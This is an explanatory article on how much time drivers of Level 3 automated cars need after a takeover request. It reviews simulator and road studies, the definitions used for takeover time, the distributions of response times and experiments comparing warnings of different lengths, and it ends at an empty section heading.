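# How much time drivers need after a takeover request, and how traffic complexity changes it

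## What a takeover request is and what the time budget measures

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads, usually motorways, as long as conditions stay within set limits. When such a car approaches a limit, it issues a takeover request, a sound normally accompanied by a message on the display, to signal that the driver must resume driving. The term in UN rules is "transition demand". The limit may be a crash blocking the lane, a stretch without lane markings or the end of the motorway. The time budget is the time from the request until the car would reach that limit if nothing changed. Engineers have to set the time budget without knowing who the driver will be or what they will be doing when the request comes.

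### One takeover, second by second

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues staged a takeover scenario in a BMW driving simulator, and many later experiments copied it. The car is in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The driver is doing a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console, and has been told that the system is flawless and needs no watching unless it issues a request. A vehicle ahead hides a crash in the same lane. At the same moment, a tone sounds, an icon lights up in the instrument cluster, and the vehicle ahead swerves away, revealing the crash seven seconds and 233 metres ahead.

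*What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) reports that with a seven-second budget, drivers take an average of 0.9 seconds to look at the road and 1.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. It also reports that in earlier studies the foot was typically on the brake pedal by about 1.5 seconds. Drivers first braked deliberately at 3.10 seconds and first steered deliberately at 3.65.

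| Event | Seconds after the request | Metres covered at 120 km/h | Seconds left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover request | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Eyes on the road | 0.9 | 30 | 6.1 |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.8 | 60 | 5.2 |
| First deliberate braking | 3.10 | 103 | 3.9 |
| First deliberate steering | 3.65 | 122 | 3.35 |
| Car reaches the wreck if nothing changes | 7.0 | 233 | 0 |

These averages come from only 13 drivers, and the last two columns assume that the car holds its speed. In the time left after the first input, the driver must either make an emergency stop or check the mirror and blind spot and move into the middle lane, which the experimenters had kept empty. After changing lanes, the driver still has to straighten the car and settle it in the new lane, so stable driving may begin well after the danger has passed.

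The stages overlap. Zeeb and colleagues assume that drivers take in the scene and decide what to do while their hands and feet are still moving. Drivers' eyes also leave the road again after the first glance. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) filmed 30 Volvo employees on public roads around Gothenburg in a car that seemed to drive itself. A second driver actually drove it from the back seat, using a wheel and pedals hidden from the participants, who believed that this person was there only as a safety measure. One second after the request, only 8% of the drivers' gaze was on the road ahead, because the message in the instrument cluster had drawn their eyes down. Their gaze took about 15 seconds to return to the pattern of ordinary driving.

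### Who has to watch the road

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and the important boundary for takeover requests is between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment. Under UN rules on driver control assistance systems, the driver remains responsible because the system only assists. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions. The driver may look away, read or watch a video, but must respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 car can bring itself to safety within its set conditions even if nobody responds, and a Level 5 car has no such restriction on where it can drive. Older German papers, including those by Gold and colleagues, use "highly automated" for what is now Level 3.

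The budget matters most at Level 3 because the request may be the driver's first sign that anything is wrong. A Level 2 driver who is supervising properly has already seen the queue or the faded lane line. Warnings on real cars can come very late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports road tests in which two vehicles reached the limits of their systems and drifted out of their lanes, one 0.56 seconds after its warning and the other 0.47 seconds after. An attentive driver might already be correcting by then, but the drivers in the BMW simulator would not yet have been looking at the road.

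Published averages often mix the two levels. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments in which drivers had their hands and feet off the controls at Level 2 or above. Anyone applying a pooled figure to a Level 3 car should check what the drivers in those experiments were doing when the request came.

### Takeover time, time budget and takeover buffer

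Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. The takeover buffer is whatever part of the budget is left at that moment. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, write the relation as an identity:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In the BMW simulator, drivers who braked had an average takeover time of 3.1 seconds, which left a buffer of 3.9 seconds in the seven-second time budget.

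A time budget only slightly longer than the takeover time may be too short for the driver to avert the danger. Tanshi and Söffker (2022), in *Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior*, argue that takeover time marks only the point where the driver has resumed significant control. It does not show whether the manoeuvre that averts the danger is finished, or has even gone well so far. The driver has to complete that manoeuvre within the buffer, the part of the budget left after the takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, therefore divide the buffer into a safety buffer, which lasts until the driver has completed the evasive action, and a comfort buffer, which is the time left afterwards.

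Once a takeover has happened, the time budget always equals the takeover time plus the buffer. Using this identity for design takes more care, because the designer has to predict the takeover time and fix the buffer before the request goes out, and both depend on the total budget. Drivers whom Gold and colleagues gave five seconds began to brake at 2.06 seconds, about a second earlier than those given seven, so two extra seconds of budget added only about one second of buffer.

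The terminology is inconsistent, and "takeover time" is the most confusing term because different papers have used it for each of the three intervals. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* uses the unambiguous term "takeover lead time" for the budget.

| Interval | Term | Other names in the literature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request to first deliberate input | Takeover time | "Intervention time" (Gold and colleagues); "takeover reaction time" (*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*) |
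| Request to hazard or limit | Time budget | "TOR-time" and, in the abstract, "take-over time" (Gold and colleagues); "takeover lead time" (*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*) |
| First deliberate input to hazard or limit | Takeover buffer | "Remaining action time" (Gold and colleagues); "maneuver response time" (Tanshi and Söffker); "takeover time" (*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*) |

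### When manual driving starts

Researchers can use the same definition of takeover time but measure to different endpoints. The international standard ISO 21959 defines it as the interval from the request to "the start of manual driving", and Liang and colleagues found two readings of that phrase in their 2026 review.

Under one definition, manual driving starts when the driver is physically back at the controls. Experimenters who use this definition measure the time until the driver's hands touch the wheel or the driver presses a button. *DeepTake* (2020), which describes a system for predicting how drivers will take over, measured the time until drivers pressed two buttons on the steering wheel together.

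The other reading requires a deliberate input, usually defined by thresholds from Gold and colleagues: a steering-wheel angle of more than 2 degrees, or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10% of its travel. They reasoned that smaller steering movements only keep the car steady and that lighter braking hardly slows it. The thresholds suit a lane change or an emergency stop better than a quiet handover, since a driver who takes over on a straight, empty road may have no reason to turn the wheel by 2 degrees. Gold and Bengler, in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* (2014), concede that researchers need another definition when the required response is to steady the car.

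The choice of reading changes the takeover time by more than a second. In the BMW simulator, the first reading gives a takeover time of 1.8 seconds and a buffer of 5.2 seconds. For a driver who brakes, the second gives a takeover time of 3.1 seconds and a buffer of 3.9 seconds, which makes the same drivers look less prepared.

The two readings also depend on different things. Zeeb and colleagues grouped 89 drivers by how long they looked away from the road during automated driving, then confronted them with a broken-down vehicle. Drivers had their hands back on the wheel after 1.14 seconds on average, with no significant difference between the groups. But those who had kept glancing up braked deliberately at 1.63 seconds, while those who had stared at the screen longest braked at 2.31. Reaching for the wheel seems to be close to a reflex, while braking requires some understanding of the situation.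 Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in 466 simulator takeovers, reported in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Data on drivers' alertness and attention improved predictions of when they would press the button. Spare capacity, meaning how far drivers felt their ability exceeded the demands of the task, was the better predictor for the first deliberate input. The second reading is safer for setting a time budget, because a hand on the wheel doesn't show that the driver knows where to steer.

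Studies that use the second reading still set different thresholds. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* uses a steering torque above 2 newton metres or a brake pedal position beyond 5%, then adds the time needed to stabilise the car, so its "total takeover time" will exceed most others. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) reports two times for each takeover, one for the first touch of the wheel or brake and one for a 2-degree steering change. Reporting both is sensible because it lets readers compare the result with studies that use either reading.

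### Two clocks

When researchers describe a seven-second budget, they nearly always mean seven seconds until the car hits something or reaches its limit. For a stationary obstacle, that time is the car's distance from the obstacle divided by its speed at the moment of the request. Regulators instead measure how long the car keeps driving normally before it starts to stop itself. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car whose driver does not respond begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the transition demand. In this manoeuvre, the car usually slows to a stop.

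A laboratory time budget ends at a collision or the loss of the lane markings, whereas the regulatory one ends when the car starts to brake. A car travelling at 130 km/h that waits ten seconds and then brakes at a moderate 2.5 m/s² covers 361 metres before braking and another 261 while stopping, so it needs about 620 metres of clear road. With a ten-second laboratory budget at the same speed, the obstacle is 361 metres away.

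The literature does not always distinguish the two. In their paper on adaptive budgets, Liang and colleagues cite the seven seconds common in simulators and the ten seconds that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers as examples of a fixed budget. The Mercedes figure is on the regulatory clock, so it does not mean that a Mercedes driver has three more seconds before an impact than a driver in a simulator. The six seconds that Pipkorn and colleagues allowed were also a deadline for switching the automation off, with no obstacle at the end.

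A car that brakes during the request complicates the laboratory clock as well. In the emergency that Zeeb and colleagues staged, one group followed a vehicle at a gap of 2.5 seconds, and that vehicle pulled out 1.5 seconds short of the obstacle. At a constant 120 km/h this leaves 4.0 seconds, or 133 metres. But the car began to brake at 2.5 m/s² as it issued the request. Solving

distance = speed × time − ½ × deceleration × time²

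for 133 metres gives 4.9 seconds, the figure that they report. Both numbers are correct. By the definition used here the budget is 4.0 seconds, and the extra 0.9 is what the car's own braking adds. A budget quoted without a note on braking could be either.

### From seconds to metres

The distance at which the car must detect the problem is its speed in metres per second (km/h divided by 3.6) multiplied by the time budget in seconds.

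| Speed | 5 s | 7 s | 10 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 km/h | 83 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 139 m | 194 m | 278 m |
| 120 km/h | 167 m | 233 m | 333 m |
| 130 km/h | 181 m | 253 m | 361 m |

The last row matters in practice because an adopted amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the maximum speed for automated lane keeping to 130 km/h. Gold and colleagues point out that sensor range limits how much time a car can give the driver, and a hazard behind another vehicle may stay hidden until the car is much closer than the sensor's rated range.

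When the hazard is moving, the time budget depends on the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. In one of Tanshi and Söffker's scenarios, a car at 130 km/h comes up behind another at 50 km/h. The gap closes at 80 km/h, so seven seconds correspond to 156 metres between the cars, compared with 253 metres if the car ahead were stationary.

### How researchers judge a takeover

A fast takeover can be a bad one, so experimenters also record what the car and driver did afterwards. The usual measures are these:

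- **Minimum time to collision:** the smallest value, during the takeover, of the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their speed and course. Higher is safer.
- **Peak braking and peak acceleration:** how hard the driver braked, or the largest combined braking and sideways acceleration. High values mean an abrupt manoeuvre, closer to the limit of tyre grip.
- **Maximum steering angle:** a large angle at motorway speed suggests a swerve.
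- **Lane position:** how far the car wanders within its lane, usually as a standard deviation.
- **Crashes:** with the obstacle or with other traffic.
- **Mirror and shoulder checks:** whether the driver looked before changing lanes.

Many experimenters add questionnaires on perceived risk, satisfaction and whether the time felt sufficient. The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues lists 38 indicators and finds no accepted standard, which is one reason two studies of the same time budget can reach opposite conclusions. For example, a driver can achieve a long minimum time to collision, which is normally a good result, by braking hard enough to endanger the vehicle behind.

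A raw value also needs a baseline. In the BMW simulator, peak acceleration averaged 5.67 m/s² in the seven-second condition. The takeovers were much rougher than manual driving, since drivers who met the same wreck while driving manually averaged 1.78 m/s².

Crash counts depend heavily on what the experimenter puts on the road. Only a minority of the drivers in the BMW simulator looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, but the middle lane was empty, so there was no car there to hit. Zeeb and colleagues sent a convoy past in the left lane just before the request. Only two of their drivers hit the broken-down vehicle, and every other collision was with a car in the adjacent lane.

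## How quickly drivers start to steer or brake

The takeover time is the lower limit of any time budget, because with a shorter budget the car reaches the hazard before the driver has steered or braked. Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 mean takeover times from 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range comes from differences in what experimenters asked drivers to do. Drivers who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared needed 0.87 seconds on average. The 19.79 seconds comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. An average over such different tasks doesn't describe any one of them, so the meta-analysis is more useful for its account of what makes takeovers faster or slower.

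### What speeds drivers up and slows them down

Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as a long and a short time budget with everything else equal. This comparison comes closest to isolating a single cause.

| Comparison within the same experiment | Change in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
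| Using a hand-held device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or by vibration, instead of a visual message only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound and vibration each rest on five or fewer experiments, so they are not reliable to the second decimal place. The direction of the warning effect is still easy to believe, because a driver who is reading can miss a dashboard icon or notice it without taking it as urgent. Refinements matter much less once drivers can hear or feel the request. Indicating the hazard's location made almost no difference to takeover time, although Zhang and colleagues allow that it may improve what the driver does next.

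Drivers respond one second faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the pooled times come from drivers who already knew what the tone meant and roughly what would follow it. Drivers were also about half a second faster when they could predict a request from a schedule, the traffic or the weather. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months has neither advantage, so 2.72 seconds probably underestimates the time needed for a first real takeover.

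Across experiments, drivers took over much faster in more urgent situations. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most eight seconds away or drivers were told to react as fast as possible. They averaged 3.03 seconds in moderately urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when drivers faced no collision or had at least 15 seconds to respond.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a regression model to all 520 means, which puts these effects on one scale. The model predicts a mean of 2.15 seconds for its baseline case, a Level 3 driver who is doing a visual task without holding a device, hears the request in an urgent situation and has no other road users to consider. The model uses the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. Holding a device multiplies the baseline by 1.26, to 2.71 seconds, and low urgency multiplies it by 1.59, to 3.43 seconds. With both, the predicted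 mean is 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59, or about 4.3 seconds, twice the baseline.

### Taking over with nothing in the way

Most of the pooled times come from urgent situations, but many real handovers will be routine, such as a planned exit from the motorway. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured takeover times when nothing was wrong. In a driving simulator, 26 people aged 20 to 52 travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a three-lane motorway with moderate traffic.

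According to Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), the request was an icon on the instrument cluster and a computer-generated voice asking the driver to resume control. No obstacle followed it, and the experimenters had told the drivers to take over only when they felt safe doing so. The participants had no other task in one drive and read an issue of *National Geographic* in another.

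| | Median | Interquartile range | Fastest | Slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No other task | 4.57 s | 1.63 s | 1.98 s | 25.75 s |
| Reading a magazine | 6.06 s | 2.39 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the times. Both medians are far above the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis. The slowest takeover came from a driver who was not reading, and it lasted more than five times the median.

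Some of the difference may come from the set-up. Drivers could switch modes with buttons on a tablet in the centre console, so the recorded times probably include reaching for the tablet and aren't strictly comparable with times to a 2-degree steering input. But drivers were asked to switch into or out of automation every 30 to 45 seconds, and that much practice should have made them quick. Neither the tablet nor the practice comes close to explaining a 25-second takeover.

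### Drivers use the time they are given

A better explanation is that drivers partly choose how long they take. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from Summala's review of braking in ordinary driving, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they see reason to. Drivers have strong reason to hurry when a wreck is seven seconds ahead. On a clear road, they put the magazine down, adjust the seat, check the mirrors and take over when it suits them, as Eriksson and Stanton had asked them to.

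The same pattern appears in the 25 earlier papers that Eriksson reviewed. When drivers had three, four, six and seven seconds to take over, their mean takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. In one of those papers, by Payre and colleagues, drivers who had 30 seconds took 8.7 seconds on average. With only two seconds' warning, they took 4.3 seconds, which was too late. When they received another 30-second request after that emergency, they took 6.8 seconds on average, perhaps because they still felt its urgency.

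Short time budgets also keep slow responses out of the data. A driver who has five seconds before a collision cannot record a takeover time of eight seconds, and researchers leave drivers who never respond out of the mean. Zhang and colleagues point out that such omissions make the published means too low.

For both reasons, a designer cannot apply a takeover time measured under a short time budget to a long one. Drivers given more time use up part of it by making their first input later, as they did in the BMW simulator when the budget rose from five seconds to seven. Many of the reading drivers, whose median was 6.06 seconds, could have moved sooner if they had needed to, so the median does not mean that half of all reading drivers would hit an obstacle six seconds away.

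Times from urgent experiments are therefore the better guide to the lower limit in an emergency, provided that the designer keeps in mind which drivers are missing from the data. They are a poor model for routine handovers. Eriksson argues that drivers rushed through an ordinary motorway exit may respond badly, without properly understanding the traffic, and that this is tolerable only when there is a danger to avoid. Map data can often show a construction zone or the end of a stretch where automated driving is permitted well in advance, so a short warning has little benefit in those cases.

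### Why the mean misleads

Even a mean from the right kind of experiment describes a driver near the middle, and the time budget has to work for slow drivers too. Nobody can respond instantly, but there is no natural upper limit on how long a driver might take. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most around a few seconds and a few much longer.

*Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation* (Dinparastdjadid, 2020) uses an invented example to show how a mean response time can mislead. Drivers have five seconds to respond but take about six, so nearly all of them crash. A new interface then cuts the mean to four seconds. If every driver responds two seconds sooner, 99% respond in time. But if the gain goes mainly to drivers who were already fairly quick, a quarter of all drivers may still crash, even though the mean is the same.

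Real data show a milder version of this. Dinparastdjadid analysed 648 takeovers from a moving-base simulator at the University of Iowa, where 76 people answered trivia questions on a tablet until a takeover request came three, six or nine seconds before the hazard. Drivers responded most slowly to a stopped car that had been hidden from view, taking 2.34 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.27). The 85th percentile was 3.72 seconds, meaning that 85% of drivers had responded by then. Across all conditions, the gap between the mean and the 85th percentile ranged from 0.14 to 1.76 seconds.

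The 85th percentile still leaves out about one driver in seven. The mean and standard deviation allow a rough estimate of what lies beyond it, on the assumption that the times follow a log-normal distribution. In such a distribution, the logarithms of the times form an ordinary bell curve. The two parameters are

σ² = ln(1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²) = ln(1 + (1.27 ÷ 2.34)²) = 0.258, so σ = 0.508

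μ = ln(mean) − σ² ÷ 2 = 0.850 − 0.129 = 0.721

and any percentile is exp(μ + zσ), where z is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 2.326 for the 99th. The table compares the result with an ordinary bell curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. The last column subtracts the log-normal figure from a seven-second budget.

| | Log-normal | Ordinary bell curve | Buffer left out of 7 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
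| Median | 2.06 s | 2.34 s | 4.94 s |
| Mean | 2.34 s | 2.34 s | 4.66 s |
| 95th percentile | 4.74 s | 4.43 s | 2.26 s |
| 99th percentile | 6.71 s | 5.29 s | 0.29 s |

Drivers have a mean buffer of more than four and a half seconds, but one in twenty has less than half of that, and one in a hundred has under 0.3 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to change lanes. A designer would miss these drivers by looking only at the mean, or by assuming a normal distribution, whose 99th percentile is 1.4 seconds too short. A car at 120 km/h travels 47 metres in that time.

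These numbers are illustrative, and the slowest drivers could take longer than this. The same log-normal curve puts the 85th percentile at 3.48 seconds, while Dinparastdjadid measured 3.72. The data also mix three time budgets and exclude drivers who did not respond or took longer than 12 seconds. Eriksson's figures give a stronger reason for caution, because they show that a log-normal curve can fit the middle of the data well and still miss the extremes. A curve that matches the median and interquartile range of the drivers with no other task puts the 99th percentile at 8.4 seconds and makes a takeover of 25.75 seconds practically impossible, yet one takeover took that long.

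Anything that slows the average driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by more. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, and Dinparastdjadid found that the experimental conditions generally shifted the 85th percentile further than the median. If a hand-held device multiplies every driver's time by 1.26, for example, it adds 0.6 seconds to a mean of 2.34 seconds but 1.7 seconds to a 99th percentile of 6.71 seconds. An estimate of the 99th percentile made by adding a fixed allowance to the mean would rise by only 0.6 seconds and miss most of the increase.

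A busy fleet will produce far more than a hundred takeovers, so times beyond the 99th percentile matter too. Zhang and colleagues mention accidents caused by times beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, and therefore decline to recommend a safe time budget based on their averages. No simulator experiment can measure times that rare. Even among Dinparastdjadid's 648 takeovers, the slowest 1% amounts to six or seven cases.

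### Phones, magazines and other tasks

Holding something seems to delay drivers more than being mentally occupied. A hand-held device added 1.33 seconds in the within-experiment comparisons, while a visual task that left the hands free added 0.29. Listening tasks and mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect in the regression model. Zhang and colleagues cite another of their experiments, in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to perceive and understand the request. Consistent with this, the magazine that drivers had to put down in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator added 1.5 seconds to the median. Eriksson suspects that some drivers also delayed the handover on purpose until they had finished switching between reading and driving.

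Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use hand-held devices where urgent requests are possible, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. Showing a film on the car's own screen leaves the driver's hands free. For a designer, this is an easier way to gain time than fitting better sensors to see another 40 metres of road.

*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (Gold, Happee and Bengler, 2018) found a smaller role for the driver's task, using models fitted to 753 simulator takeovers and checked against another 729 from five other experiments. The time budget, traffic density and repetition had strong effects, while the task explained only a minor part of the variation. However, the 753 takeovers all came from similar experiments in which two crashed vehicles blocked the lane. Such an emergency gives every driver the same strong reason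 to stop what they are doing, so the result may not hold for less urgent requests.

Most of these experiments are also artificial in that the experimenter chooses the driver's task. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters. Its 32 drivers each completed 16 trials in a moving-base simulator with a smartphone. In half the trials they used one assigned kind of app (video, audio, games or social media), and in the other half they could use any of these and switch as they liked. The car was travelling at 90 km/h in the middle lane when it came to a construction site, and the driver had either four or eight seconds to take over and merge into a line of slower cars on the right.

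Having a free choice made drivers more absorbed than being assigned an app. In the 20 seconds before the request, the typical driver with an assigned app looked at the traffic once, while the typical driver with a free choice did not look at all. Drivers with a free choice trusted the automation more (78 out of 100, against 71) but felt less ready to take over (52 against 62).

The effect on the takeover itself is less clear. Wang and colleagues examined whether the link between absorption in the phone and takeover performance differed between the two kinds of trial. It did not differ significantly for reaction time, but it did for collisions and for how sharply the car moved sideways. The link with sideways movement was stronger when drivers chose freely. In a further analysis, the number of different tasks, the number of switches between them and the time of the last switch all helped to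 predict performance.

These results don't give a number of seconds to add to a time budget. The drivers met the same construction site 16 times, far more practice than an owner would get, and 27 of the 32 were men. Wang and colleagues also treated the 506 usable trials as independent, although every driver supplied about 16 of them, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Still, the direction of the differences is worrying for anyone who relies on single-task experiments, because drivers in those experiments are probably somewhat more alert than people using their phones as they please.

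### Age, fatigue and sleep

The evidence on whether older drivers need longer is mixed. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers took longer under the same conditions and another that found no significant difference. Six of the experiments in the meta-analysis compared age groups directly, in one case with mean ages of 20 and 70, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect overall. Gold, Happee and Bengler also found that age had little influence.

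Across separate experiments, groups with older participants had slightly longer takeover times, with a correlation of 0.22. This may be due more to differences between the experiments than to age, because universities tend to test students in simple simulators, while companies with expensive simulators tend to recruit middle-aged drivers.

Older people process information more slowly on average, so the lack of a clear age effect needs explaining. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers compensate, and that they may do so by engaging less deeply in the other task or by taking over promptly even when they have time to wait. If so, equal average times do not prove equal ability, and the compensation could fail in an emergency that leaves no spare time. The experiments also include very few people over 80. Designers have no good basis for adding a fixed number of seconds for age, or for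 assuming that a time budget tested on 30-year-olds is enough for everyone.

Tiredness is harder to study, partly because the word covers several states. Liang and colleagues define fatigue as mental or physical exhaustion, which can come from hard work or from long, monotonous monitoring, and drowsiness as a strong urge to sleep. A driver can be fatigued without being drowsy. Automation makes fatigue from monotony quite likely, and if it lasts it can turn into drowsiness, which dulls the senses and slows movement.

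Zhang and colleagues had to leave drowsiness out of their analysis because experimenters have often not recorded it. Their nearest figure is the 1.19 seconds for drivers who had their eyes closed before the request. But a participant told to shut their eyes in a simulator is awake and expecting a signal, while a sleeping driver may need many seconds to respond or may not respond at all. No reasonable time budget can cover a sleeping driver, so the car has to detect that the driver is falling asleep before a takeover is needed, or handle the situation without the driver.

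### Test drivers on public roads

The shortest takeover times come from real roads, and they are easy to misread. Companies that test automated prototypes put a trained driver behind the wheel, who takes control whenever the automation fails or seems about to, an event called a disengagement. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 disengagements from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. From the same data, Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

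The overall mean of 1.14 seconds mostly reflects the manufacturers with the fastest drivers. If all four manufacturers counted equally, the mean would be at least 1.40 seconds, even if three of them had the lowest figure of 0.83. The overall mean must therefore weight manufacturers by their number of disengagements, and most of the disengagements must have come from those with quick responses.

Even the fastest reported times are plausible for the drivers who were measured. According to Eriksson, Google reported a mean of 0.84 seconds over 272 events for its professional test drivers. Eriksson also notes that people driving manually take about one second to respond when something ahead brakes unexpectedly. Test drivers are about as fast because their job is to watch the road as if they were driving, and they have no phone or magazine to put down. They may also see a problem develop and act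 without any request, in which case their response time is not measured from an alert tone.

The meta-analysis shows a smaller difference in the same direction. Drivers at Level 2, who are supposed to watch the road, averaged 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Professional training and constant attention could plausibly explain much of the remaining gap between 2.14 and 1.14 seconds. The disengagement figures can help a company plan its own road tests, but a takeover time based on them would be too short for an ordinary owner who is watching a film when the request comes.

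## What happens with short warnings and with long ones

An experiment with a single time budget cannot show whether drivers would have coped better with another, so experimenters have to compare different budgets in the same situation. They have tried budgets from 2 to 60 seconds. Two seconds is too short even for drivers who are watching the road, and distracted drivers who have to change lanes do much better with seven or eight seconds than with four. There is less evidence on longer warnings, and it is less clear whether a warning can come too early, as some researchers argue.

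### Two to eight seconds

Mok and colleagues (2015) at Stanford University tested some of the shortest warnings. Their 27 participants, mostly students, sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 45 mph (72 km/h). They had no other task, so most watched the road. A voice then announced "Emergency, automation off", and the car handed back the steering and pedals at once. Two, five or eight seconds later, the car reached roadworks that closed the right lane in a curve without lane markings, and the driver had to steer between two rows of traffic cones.

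Three of the nine drivers given two seconds' warning, or 40 metres, failed: one left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit an excavator. All 18 drivers given five or eight seconds got through, and they steered much more steadily. Mok and colleagues conclude that two seconds is too short and that five seems to be enough.

The evidence that two seconds is too short is convincing, but the evidence that five is enough is weaker. Even if 28% of all drivers would fail with five seconds, a group of nine would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no failures. These drivers were also watching the road, as a Level 2 driver should, whereas a Level 3 driver may be looking at a phone. The same researchers later tested 30 distracted drivers in *Emergency, Automation Off* (2015). In *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (2020),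 Du, Kim and colleagues cite that experiment among several in which shorter warnings led to worse takeovers.

Damböck, Farid and colleagues, in *Übernahmezeiten beim hochautomatisierten Fahren* ("takeover times in highly automated driving"), describe an experiment from 2012 that distracted drivers as completely as possible. In a fixed simulator at 100 km/h, 32 people aged 22 to 73 chased a moving target on a laptop beside them. They needed both hands for the game controller, and their pay depended on their score. Each driver met three situations with warnings of four, six and eight seconds, and once more while driving manually without the game:

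- The lane markings disappeared in a curve, so the driver only had to keep the car on course.
- The right lane ended, so the driver had to move into a lane where the cars were four seconds apart.
- The road split into three, and the driver had to read a sign to find out whether to move left or right.

All 32 drivers managed the curve, even with four seconds of warning. The lane changes were much harder, judging by how many drivers made errors.

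| Drivers who made an error, out of 32 | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | Manual driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right lane ends | 27 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Road splits | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 |

With four and six seconds of warning, drivers made significantly more errors than in manual driving. With eight seconds they made nine errors, compared with four in manual driving, and the difference was no longer significant. Damböck and colleagues conclude that drivers need eight seconds to do as well as they would manually, but this reads too much into a non-significant result. The published test statistic implies that six drivers failed at the split only after the eight-second warning, while one failed only in manual driving. With so few drivers, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size.

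On the other hand, the definition of an error was strict. Drivers failed if they began to change lanes after the right lane had become too narrow for the car, yet none of the 27 late drivers hit a barrier or a cone. If only missing the lane change or going the wrong way counts as an error at the split, drivers given six seconds already did as well as those driving manually. The drivers were also told to take over comfortably and avoid emergency manoeuvres. Damböck and colleagues therefore describe their results as the time drivers like to take, and expect that people could act faster if they had to.

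Longer warnings did not always improve comfort and safety together. In Damböck's simulator, drivers rated the curve and the split as significantly more comfortable with six seconds of warning than with four. Extending the warning to eight seconds made no significant difference to comfort, but errors kept falling. At Stanford, drivers got through the roadworks equally well with five and eight seconds, but their mean comfort rating rose from 5.2 to 8.7 out of 10. A designer who considered only comfort would choose too short a warning based on the first experiment and perhaps an unnecessarily long one based on the second.

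A larger experiment by Du and colleagues compared warnings of four and seven seconds. Eighty university students played a memory game on a mounted tablet and each went through eight takeovers, for events including a cyclist ahead, a construction zone and a curve where the sensors failed. The automation switched off as soon as the request sounded. Drivers reacted after about 2.3 seconds with either warning, which Du and colleagues attributed to the urgent appearance of every situation.

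The extra three seconds still made the takeovers better, though reaction times alone would have shown no difference. Averaged over the experimental conditions, peak acceleration fell from 3.4 to 2.5 m/s². In the four events that required a lane change, the minimum time to collision rose from 1.3 to 3.0 seconds. Part of that gain is automatic, because a driver with seven seconds of warning starts further from the hazard. But this minimum grew by just over half of the extra three seconds, so drivers must have spent much of the rest on a slower manoeuvre, which fits the lower acceleration.

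### Faster reactions, worse driving

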